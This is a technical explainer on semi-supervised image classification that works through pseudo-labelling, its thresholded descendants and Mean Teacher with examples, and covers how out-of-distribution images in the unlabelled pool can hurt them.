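# Pseudo-labelling, Mean Teacher and virtual adversarial training: how they use unlabelled data, and what out-of-distribution examples do to them

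## What is semi-supervised learning, and when can unlabelled data help?

Semi-supervised learning is machine learning from a small set of labelled examples and a much larger set of unlabelled ones. It is useful when collecting data is much easier than labelling it. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses. She has a hundred labelled photographs of each animal, and another fifty thousand unlabelled photographs that a script downloaded from the web and nobody has checked. Most of these show cats, dogs or horses, but a few show ships, and some show cars because a search for "mustang" returns cars as well as horses.

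The fifty thousand photographs are the unlabelled pool. The developer could ignore them and train on the three hundred labelled ones. That would produce the labelled-only baseline, the model a semi-supervised method has to beat. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, compared several methods on one neural network, including pseudo-labelling, Mean Teacher and virtual adversarial training (VAT), and gave the baseline the same 1,000 tuning trials as each method. With 4,000 labels from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the baseline got 20.3% of test images wrong, pseudo-labelling 17.8%, Mean Teacher 15.9% and VAT 13.9%. With 1,000 labels from SVHN, a collection of house-number digits, the baseline's error was 12.8%, pseudo-labelling's was 7.6%, and Mean Teacher's and VAT's were each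 a little under 5.7%. In these tests, all the unlabelled images belonged to the target classes. When other classes are mixed in, a method can do worse than the baseline.

### Scores, probabilities and losses

For each photograph the network's last layer computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. Say a photograph gets 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

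pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of class i. The exponentials here are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities come out at 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The highest of them, 0.665, is the model's confidence. The formula leaves no room for "none of these": a photograph of a ship also gets three probabilities that sum to one, and one of the animals has to come out on top. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct, and expected calibration error is a common measure of the mismatch.

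Cross-entropy compares a prediction p with a target y:

cross-entropy = −Σᵢ yᵢ log pᵢ

When the target is an ordinary label, all of its probability is on one class, so the sum reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave that class. Using natural logarithms, the loss is −log 0.665, or 0.41, if the photograph shows a cat, and 2.41 if it shows a horse.

Entropy needs no target. It measures how spread out a prediction is:

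entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log k, when k classes share it equally. For three classes the maximum is 1.10. The prediction above has an entropy of 0.83, whereas a prediction of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.11.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

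Suppose the developer crops the photograph slightly and the prediction moves from (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The KL divergence from the old prediction to the new one is 0.060. It would be zero if the crop had not changed the prediction. The order matters, since swapping the two predictions gives 0.064. Cross-entropy is the entropy of the target plus the KL divergence from target to prediction. If the old prediction is the target for the new one, that is 0.83 + 0.06 = 0.89. As long as the target stays fixed, its entropy is constant, so lowering cross-entropy lowers KL divergence by the same amount.

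### The objective the three methods share

Guo, Zhou and Li (2022), in *Robust Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, write the training objective of semi-supervised methods as a sum:

total loss = labelled loss + λ × unlabelled loss

The labelled loss is typically the average cross-entropy over the labelled examples. The developer chooses the weight λ, which is a positive number. A value close to zero gives roughly the labelled-only baseline, while a very high value makes the unlabelled pool outweigh the three hundred labels.

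Pseudo-labelling, Mean Teacher and VAT differ in the unlabelled loss. Pseudo-labelling treats the model's top class as the label and applies cross-entropy. Mean Teacher penalises differences between the model's predictions and those of an averaged copy of itself. VAT looks for the tiny change to a photograph that would alter the prediction most, and penalises the resulting change in prediction. Mean Teacher and VAT both use a consistency loss, which penalises different predictions on two versions of the same example. None of the three unlabelled losses uses true labels, so anything the model learns from them about cats and dogs has to come from how the photographs are distributed.

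### Why unlabelled points can move a boundary

Whether that distribution carries information about the classes depends on the problem. Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006) explain in *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* that unlabelled data can help only if knowledge of p(x), the distribution of the inputs, is useful for inferring p(y|x), the probability of a label given an input. They describe several assumptions under which it would be, three of which matter here.

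Under the smoothness assumption, two inputs that lie close together in a densely populated region should have the same or similar outputs. A small change to a photograph, for example, should not change its class. The assumption also implies that two distant points probably share a class if a path through a dense region links them. The cluster assumption is that points in the same cluster are likely to belong to the same class. A class may still occupy several clusters, such as one for black cats and another for ginger cats, but a cluster should not mix classes. The low-density assumption is that the decision boundary, the line where the predicted class changes, should run through a region with few points. This is another form of the cluster assumption, because a boundary through a crowded region would cut a cluster in two. Chapelle and his co-authors illustrate it with handwritten digits.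 A shape on the boundary between 0 and 1 would be something like a very elongated zero, which people hardly ever write.

The usual toy example is the "two moons" dataset, which Oliver and colleagues also use. Its points form two interlocking crescents, one per class, and only a few points have labels. A small network trained on the labelled points alone learns a boundary that ignores the curve of the crescents, because many different boundaries fit so few labels about equally well. The unlabelled points show the shape of the crescents and the empty gap between them. The tip of a crescent may be far from the nearest label of its own class, but a chain of neighbouring points connects the two.

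A consistency loss can move the decision boundary into the low-density channel between clusters without a clustering algorithm. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) explains that requiring consistent predictions under small perturbations pushes the boundary towards low-density regions. If the boundary runs through the middle of a crescent-shaped cluster, small perturbations carry many nearby points across it, and each crossing adds to the loss. A boundary in the channel adds little to the loss because few points lie near it. Pseudo-labelling has a similar effect because predictions are least certain near a boundary, so a model can be confident about a large group of points only if the boundary stays away from them.

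When the assumptions hold, the gain can be very large. Mey and Loog (2019) survey the theory in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*. In the standard setting, the gap between a trained classifier and the best one available shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many labels. Under strong forms of the cluster assumption, the gap can shrink exponentially in n, because once the clusters have been found from unlabelled data, labels are needed only to assign a class to each cluster. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled Data*, prove that semi-supervised learning significantly outperforms supervised learning on large classes of problems.

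### When the clusters do not match the classes

The same approach fails when the gap in the data doesn't follow the class boundary. In *Generate Sliced Cookie dataset*, from the documentation of the semi-supervised learning software package RSSL, the points fill a disc with a wide empty strip down the middle. The true class boundary runs along the strip in one setting and at right angles to it in the other, where the classes are the top and bottom halves of the disc but the visible clusters are the left and right halves. In that second setting, a method that looks for sparse regions will tend to put its boundary along the strip and get half the points wrong, which is no better than chance. A few labelled points at the top and bottom, used alone, would have given a better boundary.

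Krijthe (2016), in *RSSL*, measured this kind of failure with self-learning, a forerunner of pseudo-labelling in which a classifier labels the unlabelled points and then trains on those labels. He gave it ten labelled points and between 2 and 1,024 unlabelled ones, and repeated the experiment a hundred times. Adding more unlabelled points lowered the error when the layout of the data matched the classes, but raised it when the layout did not. Krijthe also notes that someone with very few labels may not have enough of them to detect the increase in error.

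Trouble also arises in less contrived cases than a disc sliced the wrong way. *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) gives examples in which each class forms a single cluster and a low-density boundary is still a bad one. For example, two classes might lie on a line, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one centred on 0 and the other on 2. The best boundary is at 1, halfway between them, where the combined data are densest. A cut there misclassifies about 16% of the points. A cut at 3, where the points are only half as dense, misclassifies about 42%.

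Ben-David and his co-authors also prove a more general limit. For simple classifiers on a line and a smooth distribution of inputs, even knowing that distribution perfectly reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, such as 2, unless we assume something about how the labels relate to the distribution. The exponential gains therefore come from the assumption, and the unlabelled pool only lets a method use it. Semi-supervised methods also can't be guaranteed to do no harm. Mey and Loog include a proof that, for a broad family of classifiers and under mild conditions, there is always some labelling of the unlabelled points for which the semi-supervised solution does worse on those points than the supervised one.

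The direction of causation gives a hint, in advance, about whether unlabelled data will help. Mey and Loog describe an analysis by Schölkopf and others in which unlabelled data don't help to predict an effect from its causes but may help to predict a cause from its effects. In predicting a disease, for example, unlabelled records of symptoms could be useful where unlabelled records of risk factors are not. Photographs are arguably like symptoms, since the animal in front of the camera determines the pixels.

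### What counts as out of distribution

The cars and ships are the first unlabelled examples so far that belong to none of the target classes. An example is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same classes and the same source as the labelled data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if its class or source is different. A class that appears in the unlabelled pool but not in the labelled data is called an unseen class, so the animal pool has at least two, cars and ships.

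Out-of-distribution examples are hard to keep out of unlabelled data. *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning in Open Environments* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2024) notes that people collect this data with little checking, often by keyword search, and that checking it all by hand would defeat the purpose of using unlabelled data. In some applications, almost none of the unlabelled data is in-distribution. Oliver and colleagues imagine a developer who wants to recognise ten particular people and uses photographs of strangers as her unlabelled data.

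*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) formally defines two kinds of shift between training and test data. In a semantic shift, the two datasets have no classes in common. In a covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same, so the classes are the same but the inputs look different. Guo, Zhou and Li illustrate both with a cat-and-dog classifier, whose unlabelled pool might contain planes and ships, or cartoons and sketches of cats and dogs. The classifier can still give a cartoon cat the correct pseudo-label, but any pseudo-label it gives a ship will be wrong.

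The meaning of "out-of-distribution" (OOD) also varies. Research on OOD detection generally counts the cartoon cat as in-distribution (ID) because a classifier should recognise it. *COOkeD* (2025) follows that rule, and *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, puts such images in a separate category called "covariate-shifted ID".

Near-OOD examples resemble the target classes, and far-OOD examples are plainly unrelated to them. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, *C-Score* (Chen, Fu et al., 2026) treats two other photograph collections, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, as near, and house numbers, handwritten digits, textures and random noise as far. *USE* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) applies the distinction to text: for a model that learns to rate Yelp reviews, film reviews are near and news articles are far. The border between near and far is not sharp. *COOkeD* defines near-OOD data as differing from the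 ID data only in their classes, and far-OOD data as differing in appearance as well. By that definition, STL-10 is an odd choice for a near-OOD set, because nine of its ten classes are also CIFAR-10 classes, so most of its images differ from CIFAR-10 in their source and not in their class.

### Two meanings of "50% contamination"

The contamination ratio is the OOD share of the unlabelled pool, counted either by class or by image. If the pool holds 4,000 cats, 4,000 dogs, 1,000 cars and 1,000 ships, and the labelled data contains only cats and dogs, the ratio is 50% by class but 20% by image.

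Both measures are in use. Oliver and colleagues count classes. They trained on CIFAR-10's six animal classes with 400 labels each and drew the pool from four classes, and their "25%" means that one of those four was not among the six. The *C-Score* and *USE* papers count images:

r = N_OOD / (N_ID + N_OOD)

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so the two measures should roughly agree in Oliver and colleagues' experiment. The experiments also build their pools differently. Oliver and colleagues' pool always has four classes, so each unseen class replaces a familiar one, and the model gets useless images in place of useful ones. If accuracy falls, the missing animal images may be part of the reason. The *C-Score* and *USE* experiments on images keep 50,000 ID images in the pool throughout and add OOD images to them, so r = 0.5 means 50,000 of each. Missing ID images therefore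 can't explain a fall in accuracy there.

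## How does pseudo-labelling train a model on its own predictions?

*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) proposed pseudo-labelling as a simple way to train a neural network on labelled and unlabelled data at the same time. Self-training, the broader idea of training a model on its own predictions, was already decades old. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2024) credits Lee with bringing it to deep learning for images and presents most later methods as improvements on his.

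### Lee's procedure

Each training step in Lee's experiments uses 32 labelled images and 256 unlabelled ones. The network computes its outputs for each unlabelled image, and the class with the highest output becomes that image's pseudo-label. Lee then applies the same cross-entropy loss to both sets of images and updates the weights. He recomputes the pseudo-labels at every update, so an image's pseudo-label may change during training.

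The total loss has the form that all three methods share, but the weight on the unlabelled loss, which Lee writes as α(t), changes over time. For the first 100 epochs (passes through the training data), α is zero and the network learns from the labels alone. It then rises linearly to 3 at epoch 600 and stays there. Lee expected the slow rise to help training avoid poor solutions, in which many pseudo-labels are wrong.

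Lee's network has a separate sigmoid output for each class, a number between 0 and 1 computed independently of the other classes, and the loss adds up one cross-entropy term per class. Later versions generally use softmax instead, and so do the calculations below.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, pseudo-labelling cut the test error from 21.9% to 16.2% with 100 labels and from 3.7% to 2.8% with 3,000. When Lee also pre-trained the network to reconstruct corrupted images, the error with 100 labels fell to 10.5%. However, he chose some settings using 1,000 additional labelled images, which someone with only 100 labels would not have.

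### One update, worked through

Suppose the softmax probabilities for an unlabelled photograph are 0.40 for cat, 0.35 for dog and 0.25 for horse. The pseudo-label is cat, so the target is (1, 0, 0) and the loss is −log 0.40, or 0.92. Training reduces the loss by moving against its gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each logit. For softmax with cross-entropy and a fixed target, the gradient is the prediction minus the target:

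∂loss/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

Here the gradient is −0.60, 0.35 and 0.25. Moving against it raises the cat logit and lowers the other two. Adjusting the logits directly with a step size of 0.5 would change the probabilities to 0.51, 0.28 and 0.21. In practice the step changes the network's weights, so it also shifts the predictions for other photographs.

This calculation doesn't use the true class, so the update makes the model more confident in "cat" whether the photograph shows a cat, a dog or a ship. If it shows a dog, the correct gradient was 0.40, −0.65 and 0.25, and the update has lowered the probability of "dog" from 0.35 to 0.28.

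For a photograph with probabilities of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, the gradient is −0.04, 0.03 and 0.01. The top-class gradient is a fifteenth of its size in the previous example, and the same step raises the confidence only from 0.960 to 0.961. Without a threshold, the photographs with the least reliable pseudo-labels therefore change the model the most.

The method can still work because the model uses the same weights for every photograph. If most photographs in a cluster get the right pseudo-label, training on them can also shift the model's predictions for uncertain ones nearby towards that label. This again relies on the cluster assumption, and it needs an initial model that is right more often than wrong in each cluster.

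### The link to entropy minimisation

Lee describes his method as "in effect equivalent" to entropy regularisation, an older technique from Grandvalet and Bengio's *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004). With standard maximum-likelihood training, a model learns nothing from an unlabelled example, because any set of class probabilities that sums to one fits it equally well. Earlier theory had shown that unlabelled examples carry less information the more the classes overlap, so Grandvalet and Bengio assume that the classes overlap little. They measure the overlap by the entropy of the model's predictions on unlabelled examples, and add this entropy to the labelled loss as a penalty with weight λ.

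They tested the penalty on a simple linear classifier with artificial two-class data. Averaged over 75 set-ups, it reduced the error from 14.9% to 14.1%, compared with 10.4% when every label was known. Unlabelled data helped most where the classes were well separated. In another experiment, the true boundary ran through the middle of each cluster, so the penalty was no use. There were enough labels for tuning to bring λ, the penalty's weight, almost to zero, and the classifier did about as well as the labelled-only baseline.

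Lee's measurements support the connection. On MNIST with 600 labels, pseudo-labels lowered the average entropy from 0.035 to 0.007 on the unlabelled digits and from 0.032 to 0.011 on the test digits. Both losses also reach zero only when one class has all the probability. Their gradients differ a good deal, however, as the two photographs show:

| Prediction | Gradient with a pseudo-label | Gradient of the entropy |
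|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | −0.60, 0.35, 0.25 | −0.07, −0.01, 0.08 |
| 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | −0.04, 0.03, 0.01 | −0.14, 0.10, 0.04 |

On the doubtful photograph, the pseudo-label pushes the cat logit about nine times as hard as the entropy penalty does. The penalty also raises the dog logit slightly, because moving probability away from horse is enough to make the prediction less even. Pseudo-labelling therefore forces an early choice between cat and dog that entropy minimisation largely leaves open. On the confident photograph, the entropy penalty pushes harder than the pseudo-label. The two losses are thus closer to equivalent in the predictions they eventually produce than in how they change the model during training.

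A network can make low-entropy predictions and still have a poor boundary. When Oliver and colleagues applied entropy minimisation to the two moons dataset, the network became extremely confident everywhere, but its boundary wiggled around individual points. A network can become this confident simply by making its logits larger. Grandvalet and Bengio had anticipated the problem and added a second penalty to keep the classifier smooth.

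### When did the confidence threshold arrive?

Lee's paper contains no confidence threshold. Every unlabelled image gets a pseudo-label, however doubtful, and α(t) is the only brake.

Later papers often describe the method differently. Oliver and colleagues define pseudo-labelling as keeping only the labels predicted with confidence above a threshold, which was 0.95 in their experiments. Their 17.8% error on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from a version that Lee did not propose. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) cites Lee for the threshold.

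The confidence threshold came from the older self-training literature. Nine years before Lee, Grandvalet and Bengio described self-training as a process in which a learner labels the examples it has already classified with confidence. *FlexMatch* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2005 paper on object detection that used only sufficiently confident predictions. By 2018 the threshold had become part of what researchers meant by "pseudo-labelling". *DoubleMatch* (2022) traces FixMatch's threshold to a more recent method, Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA, 2019), which also ignores unlabelled images when the model's confidence is low.

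A threshold of 0.95 would discard the first photograph above and keep the second. It removes the large, unreliable updates and leaves the small ones. Oliver and colleagues point out that the thresholded method lowers the entropy of predictions only where it was already low. The threshold also keeps wrong labels that the model predicts with high confidence.

### Confirmation bias

Once the model has learned a wrong pseudo-label for an image, it is more likely to give that image the same label again. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) calls this overfitting to the network's own errors "confirmation bias". The unlabelled loss on that image can't correct the error, because its target comes from the wrong prediction. The correction has to come from training on labelled data or other unlabelled images, which updates the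 same weights.

They started with a plain form of pseudo-labelling, slightly different from Lee's. After ten epochs on labelled data, they stored the network's full softmax output for each unlabelled image, used it as a "soft" target and replaced it at the end of every epoch. They used no threshold. They added one penalty for putting every image in one class and another for spreading the probabilities too evenly.

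Arazo and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was mixup, which blends two images and their labels in the same proportions. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has the target 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog, which discourages extreme confidence. The second was to raise the minimum number of labelled images in each batch to 16. With 500 labels among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, a random batch of 100 contains about one labelled image, so pseudo-labels dominate the loss.

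With 500 labels, the plain method got 52.4% of the validation images wrong. The minimum alone reduced this to 35.1%, mixup alone to 32.1%, and the two together to 13.7%. With 4,000 labels, the plain method's error was 11.4% and the combination's was 6.9%. With 500 labels, the plain method was probably worse than using no unlabelled data, since a labelled-only network in the same study had a test error of 43.6%, although that network benefited from additional regularisation that the plain method lacked.

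Arazo and colleagues also tracked how certain the network was of its wrong predictions. This certainty rose dramatically during plain training, and both remedies slowed the rise. But the remedies don't necessarily work as well on other networks. On a Wide ResNet, the type of network that Oliver and colleagues used, the combination still left an error of 29.5% with 500 labels. It took dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) and random colour changes to bring the error down to 10.9%.

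Mistakes in the pseudo-labels matter most early in training. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) tested this with FlexMatch, a later descendant of pseudo-labelling, and reported that supplying additional pseudo-labels helped more early in training, when the model's own labels contain the most errors.

### FixMatch: label one version, train on another

Much of the later evidence concerns FixMatch and its relatives, which combine pseudo-labels with a consistency loss. Sohn and colleagues make two versions of each unlabelled image. For the weakly altered one, they shift the image slightly and, on most datasets, flip it at random. If the network's confidence on this version is at least 0.95, its top class becomes the pseudo-label. For the strongly altered version, they apply heavy distortions, such as inverted colours or changed contrast, and blank out a patch.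 The network then has to predict the pseudo-label from the distorted image:

unlabelled loss = average of [1 if confidence on weak version ≥ 0.95, otherwise 0] × cross-entropy(pseudo-label, prediction on strong version)

The average runs over all the unlabelled images in the batch, including those that contribute zero.

Suppose the network in the second version gives "cat" a probability of 0.96 on the weakly altered photograph but only 0.40 on the distorted one, with 0.35 for dog and 0.25 for horse. The pseudo-label passes the threshold, and the gradient is −0.60, 0.35 and 0.25. This is the same gradient that the doubtful photograph produced under Lee's method, but the label now comes from a confident prediction.

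FixMatch depends on altering one version of each image weakly and the other strongly. When Sohn and colleagues used weak alterations for both, accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%, close to random guessing. When they used strong alterations for both, training broke down early. FixMatch also uses a fixed weight for the unlabelled loss, so it doesn't need a rising schedule like Lee's. Few images clear the threshold at first, so the loss starts small and grows as more images clear it.

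With 250 CIFAR-10 labels and all methods run in the same codebase, the error was 49.8% for pseudo-labelling, 32.3% for Mean Teacher and 5.1% for FixMatch. Strong distortions alone don't explain FixMatch's lower error, because a network trained with them on only the labelled images still got 39% to 42% wrong. FixMatch and pseudo-labelling evidently behave very differently even on clean data, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

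Sohn and colleagues also varied the threshold. These are the figures at the end of training, for one set of 250 labels:

| Threshold | Pseudo-labels kept | Kept labels that were wrong | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100.0% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 0.50 | 100.0% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 0.90 | 99.2% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.95 | 98.1% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 92.1% | 2.1% | 5.1% |

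Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.95 removed less than 2% of the pseudo-labels and nearly halved the share that were wrong. Raising it to 0.99 left fewer but more accurate labels, and the test error did not improve. Sohn and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than quantity. The table supports that for low thresholds, but the results from 0.90 upwards are too close to rank on a single set of labels, since FixMatch's results with 250 labels varied by about a third of a percentage point from one set to another.

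### FlexMatch and FreeMatch: thresholds that move

A fixed threshold of 0.95 favours the classes that the model learns first. If the model's predictions quickly reach the threshold for cats but stay below it for horses, most of its pseudo-labels will be cats, and its accuracy on horses will fall further behind. Zhang and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels. After 200,000 training steps, FixMatch had learned roughly half the classes poorly, and its overall accuracy was 56%.

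Their method, FlexMatch, gives each class its own threshold. It counts the unlabelled images that the model assigns to class c with a confidence above 0.95, and divides by the count for the leading class. If the result is β, then

threshold for class c = 0.95 × β / (2 − β)

Suppose the counts are 20,000 cats, 16,000 dogs and 10,000 horses. The values of β are then 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and the thresholds are 0.95, 0.63 and 0.32. With three classes, the top probability cannot be below 0.33, so the model now accepts every photograph it classifies as a horse. At the start of training, when most of the pool has not yet reached 0.95, a warm-up rule replaces the leading class's count with the number of unused images. This keeps all the thresholds near zero, so the model trains on most of the pool from the beginning, whereas FixMatch would use very little of it.

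FlexMatch thus accepts less reliable labels to get more of them, particularly for the classes that lag. At 200,000 steps, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it cut the final error with 400 labels from 46.4% to 39.9%. But on the SVHN house numbers, it raised the error from 3.8% to 8.2% with 40 labels and from 2.0% to 6.7% with 1,000.

The likely reason, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that some digits are rarer than others in SVHN. FlexMatch treats a low count as a sign that the class is hard to learn, so a rare digit keeps a low threshold even after the model has learned it well, and the model continues to train on wrong labels. The method works best when the pool contains roughly equal numbers of each class, which nobody can check without labels.

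Zhang and colleagues also added the moving thresholds to ordinary pseudo-labelling, where they helped little. The error fell from 74.6% to 73.7% with 40 labels on CIFAR-10, but rose from 9.4% to 12.1% with 1,000 labels on SVHN. The thresholds seem to need FixMatch's strong distortions, or something like them, to help much.

FlexMatch's thresholds move, but never above 0.95. *FreeMatch* (2022) lets the ceiling move as well. It sets an overall threshold equal to a running average of the model's confidence on the unlabelled images, in which older batches count less and less. It keeps a similar average of the probability that the model gives to each class, and lowers the threshold for classes with a low average:

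threshold for class c = overall threshold × (average probability of c / highest such average)

If the average confidence is 0.60 and the class averages are 0.40 for cats, 0.35 for dogs and 0.25 for horses, the thresholds are 0.60, 0.53 and 0.38 respectively. FreeMatch also adds a "fairness" loss that encourages the model to spread its predictions over all the classes.

*Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) explains that low thresholds early in training let in more of the data and speed up learning, while higher thresholds later keep out wrong labels and reduce confirmation bias. This relies on confidence rising because the model is improving. Confirmation bias also raises confidence, and an average of the model's confidence can't distinguish the two causes. An overconfident model would raise the threshold, but its confidence in wrong predictions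 would rise too.

### SoftMatch: a weight instead of a cut-off

With any threshold, a tiny difference in confidence can decide whether an image counts fully or not at all. FixMatch uses a label with a confidence of 0.951 and ignores one at 0.949. *SoftMatch* (2023) replaces the cut-off with a weight. Pseudo-labels with at least the average confidence get the full weight, and those below it get less. If the average is 0.70, a label at 0.72 counts fully and one at 0.65 counts somewhat less, whereas FixMatch would discard both.

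*SoftMatch* gives a lower bound of half the maximum weight for the average weight of the pseudo-labels at the start of training, when the model is unsure about most images. As training proceeds, labels with below-average confidence lose more of their weight. The method keeps many pseudo-labels in use and relies on the smaller weights to limit the damage from wrong ones. As with a threshold, this protects only against errors that the model makes with low confidence. A wrong label with above-average confidence still gets full weight.

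## How does Mean Teacher use an averaged copy of the model?

Mean Teacher trains one network, the student, and keeps a second, the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's. The teacher provides the student's targets for unlabelled examples. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017) proposed Mean Teacher in *Mean teachers are better role models* as an improvement on two earlier methods, the Pi-model and temporal ensembling.

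### The Pi-model and temporal ensembling

Both earlier methods appear in their best-known form in Laine and Aila (2016), *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*. The Pi-model passes each image through the same network twice. Random shifts and flips, noise added to the pixels and dropout make the two predictions, p and q, come out differently, and the consistency loss is their mean squared difference over the k classes:

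unlabelled loss = (1/k) Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

If the first pass gives a cat photograph probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and the second gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the loss is 0.017.

A network can also bring this loss to zero by giving every image the same prediction. Like Lee with pseudo-labels, Laine and Aila therefore raise the weight on the loss slowly, over the first 80 epochs. When the weight rose too fast, the network easily got stuck in a solution that did not classify anything meaningfully.

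The Pi-model's weakness is its target, which comes from a single noisy pass through a network that is still changing. Oliver and colleagues call such a target potentially unstable. The loss also adjusts both predictions. If one pass over a cat image gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.4, training lowers the better prediction as well as raising the worse one.

Temporal ensembling steadies the target by averaging over time. It stores a running average Z of the network's predictions for each image, and updates it after every epoch with the latest prediction z:

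Z ← 0.6 × Z + 0.4 × z

Because Z starts at zero, the method divides it by 1 − 0.6ᵗ after t epochs to get the target. Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 in the first three epochs. Z is then 0.48, and dividing by 0.784 gives a target of 0.61. Each image needs only one pass per epoch, so training is about twice as fast as with the Pi-model. On SVHN with 500 labels, temporal ensembling cut the error from 6.7% to 5.1%. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the error barely changed, from 12.4% to 12.2%.

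The drawback is that each target changes only once per epoch, and an epoch gets longer as the unlabelled pool grows. In one experiment, Laine and Aila added 500,000 unlabelled images and used a random 50,000 of them in each epoch. An image's target then changed about once every ten epochs, or some 10,000 network updates. With a continuous stream of new images, the method has no earlier predictions to average.

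### One training step

Tarvainen and Valpola average the network's weights instead of its predictions. The student and the teacher have the same architecture, and a training step goes as follows:

1. The student makes predictions for a batch of labelled and unlabelled images, with random alterations and dropout.
2. The teacher makes predictions for the same images, with its own random alterations and dropout.
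3. The labelled loss is the usual cross-entropy, computed on the student's predictions. The consistency loss is the mean squared difference between the student's and the teacher's predictions.
4. Gradient descent updates the student's weights. It treats the teacher's predictions as constants, so no gradient passes through the teacher.
5. The teacher's weights θ′ move slightly towards the student's new weights θ:

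θ′ₜ = α θ′ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) θₜ

This kind of running average is called an exponential moving average (EMA), and its decay α is a number just below 1. As in the Pi-model, the weight on the consistency loss rises over about the first 80 epochs. The rise follows the curve exp(−5(1 − x)²), where x runs from 0 to 1, so the weight is only 29% of its maximum halfway through the rise.

Suppose the teacher gives an unlabelled photograph class probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the student gives it 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The consistency loss is 0.036, and reducing it raises the student's logit for cat, the first class, and lowers the other two. In this step, the teacher moves towards the student's poorer prediction only through the small change in the average.

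### How far back the average reaches

The student's weights from k steps ago make up a share of (1 − α)αᵏ of the teacher's weights, so the latest n steps together make up 1 − αⁿ. With a decay α of 0.999, the current student contributes only 0.1%, and about the last 693 steps contribute half. With a decay of 0.99, about the last 69 steps contribute half.

On CIFAR-10, with 100 images in a batch, a half-life of 693 steps is about 1.4 epochs. Temporal ensembling with its factor of 0.6 has almost exactly the same half-life. The two methods therefore average over a similar span of training, and Mean Teacher's advantage is that every update of the student immediately affects the teacher's predictions for all images, including those the student has not seen for a while.

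The best decay depends on how fast the student is improving. Early in training it improves quickly, so older weights are much worse than recent ones and a shorter average works better. If the teacher starts from the student's random initial weights, they still make up 37% of the average after 1,000 steps with a decay of 0.999, but almost none of it with 0.99. Later, the student improves slowly and fluctuates from step to step, and a longer average smooths out the fluctuations. Tarvainen and Valpola used 0.99 for the first 40,000 steps on SVHN and 0.999 afterwards, which helped training with 250 labels converge reliably. If the decay is too low late in training, the teacher is nearly a copy of the current student. With a decay of zero it is an exact copy, and the method becomes a version of the Pi-model.

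No single decay rate suits every set-up. Tarvainen and Valpola used 0.999 throughout on CIFAR-10 with a small network, 0.97 or 0.99 with a larger one, and 0.9997 on ImageNet. Oliver and colleagues settled on 0.95, which gives a half-life of only 14 steps.

### The original results

Tarvainen and Valpola report these test errors, in per cent, for a 13-layer network. The figures for temporal ensembling come from Laine and Aila, who used a similar network.

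| Data and labels | Labelled-only | Pi-model | Temporal ensembling | Mean Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 250 | 27.77 | 9.69 | – | 4.35 |
| SVHN, 500 | 16.88 | 6.83 | 5.12 | 4.18 |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 12.32 | 4.95 | 4.42 | 3.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 46.43 | 27.36 | – | 21.55 |
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 | 33.94 | 18.02 | – | 15.73 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 20.66 | 13.20 | 12.16 | 12.31 |

The averaged teacher helps most when labels are scarce. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, Mean Teacher did no better than temporal ensembling, and without random shifts and flips it did slightly worse than the Pi-model (17.7% error against 17.1%). With every image labelled, Mean Teacher and the Pi-model performed about equally on SVHN and CIFAR-10. In Oliver and colleagues' comparison, Mean Teacher's error was 1.5 percentage points lower than the Pi-model's on SVHN, but only 0.5 points lower on CIFAR-10.

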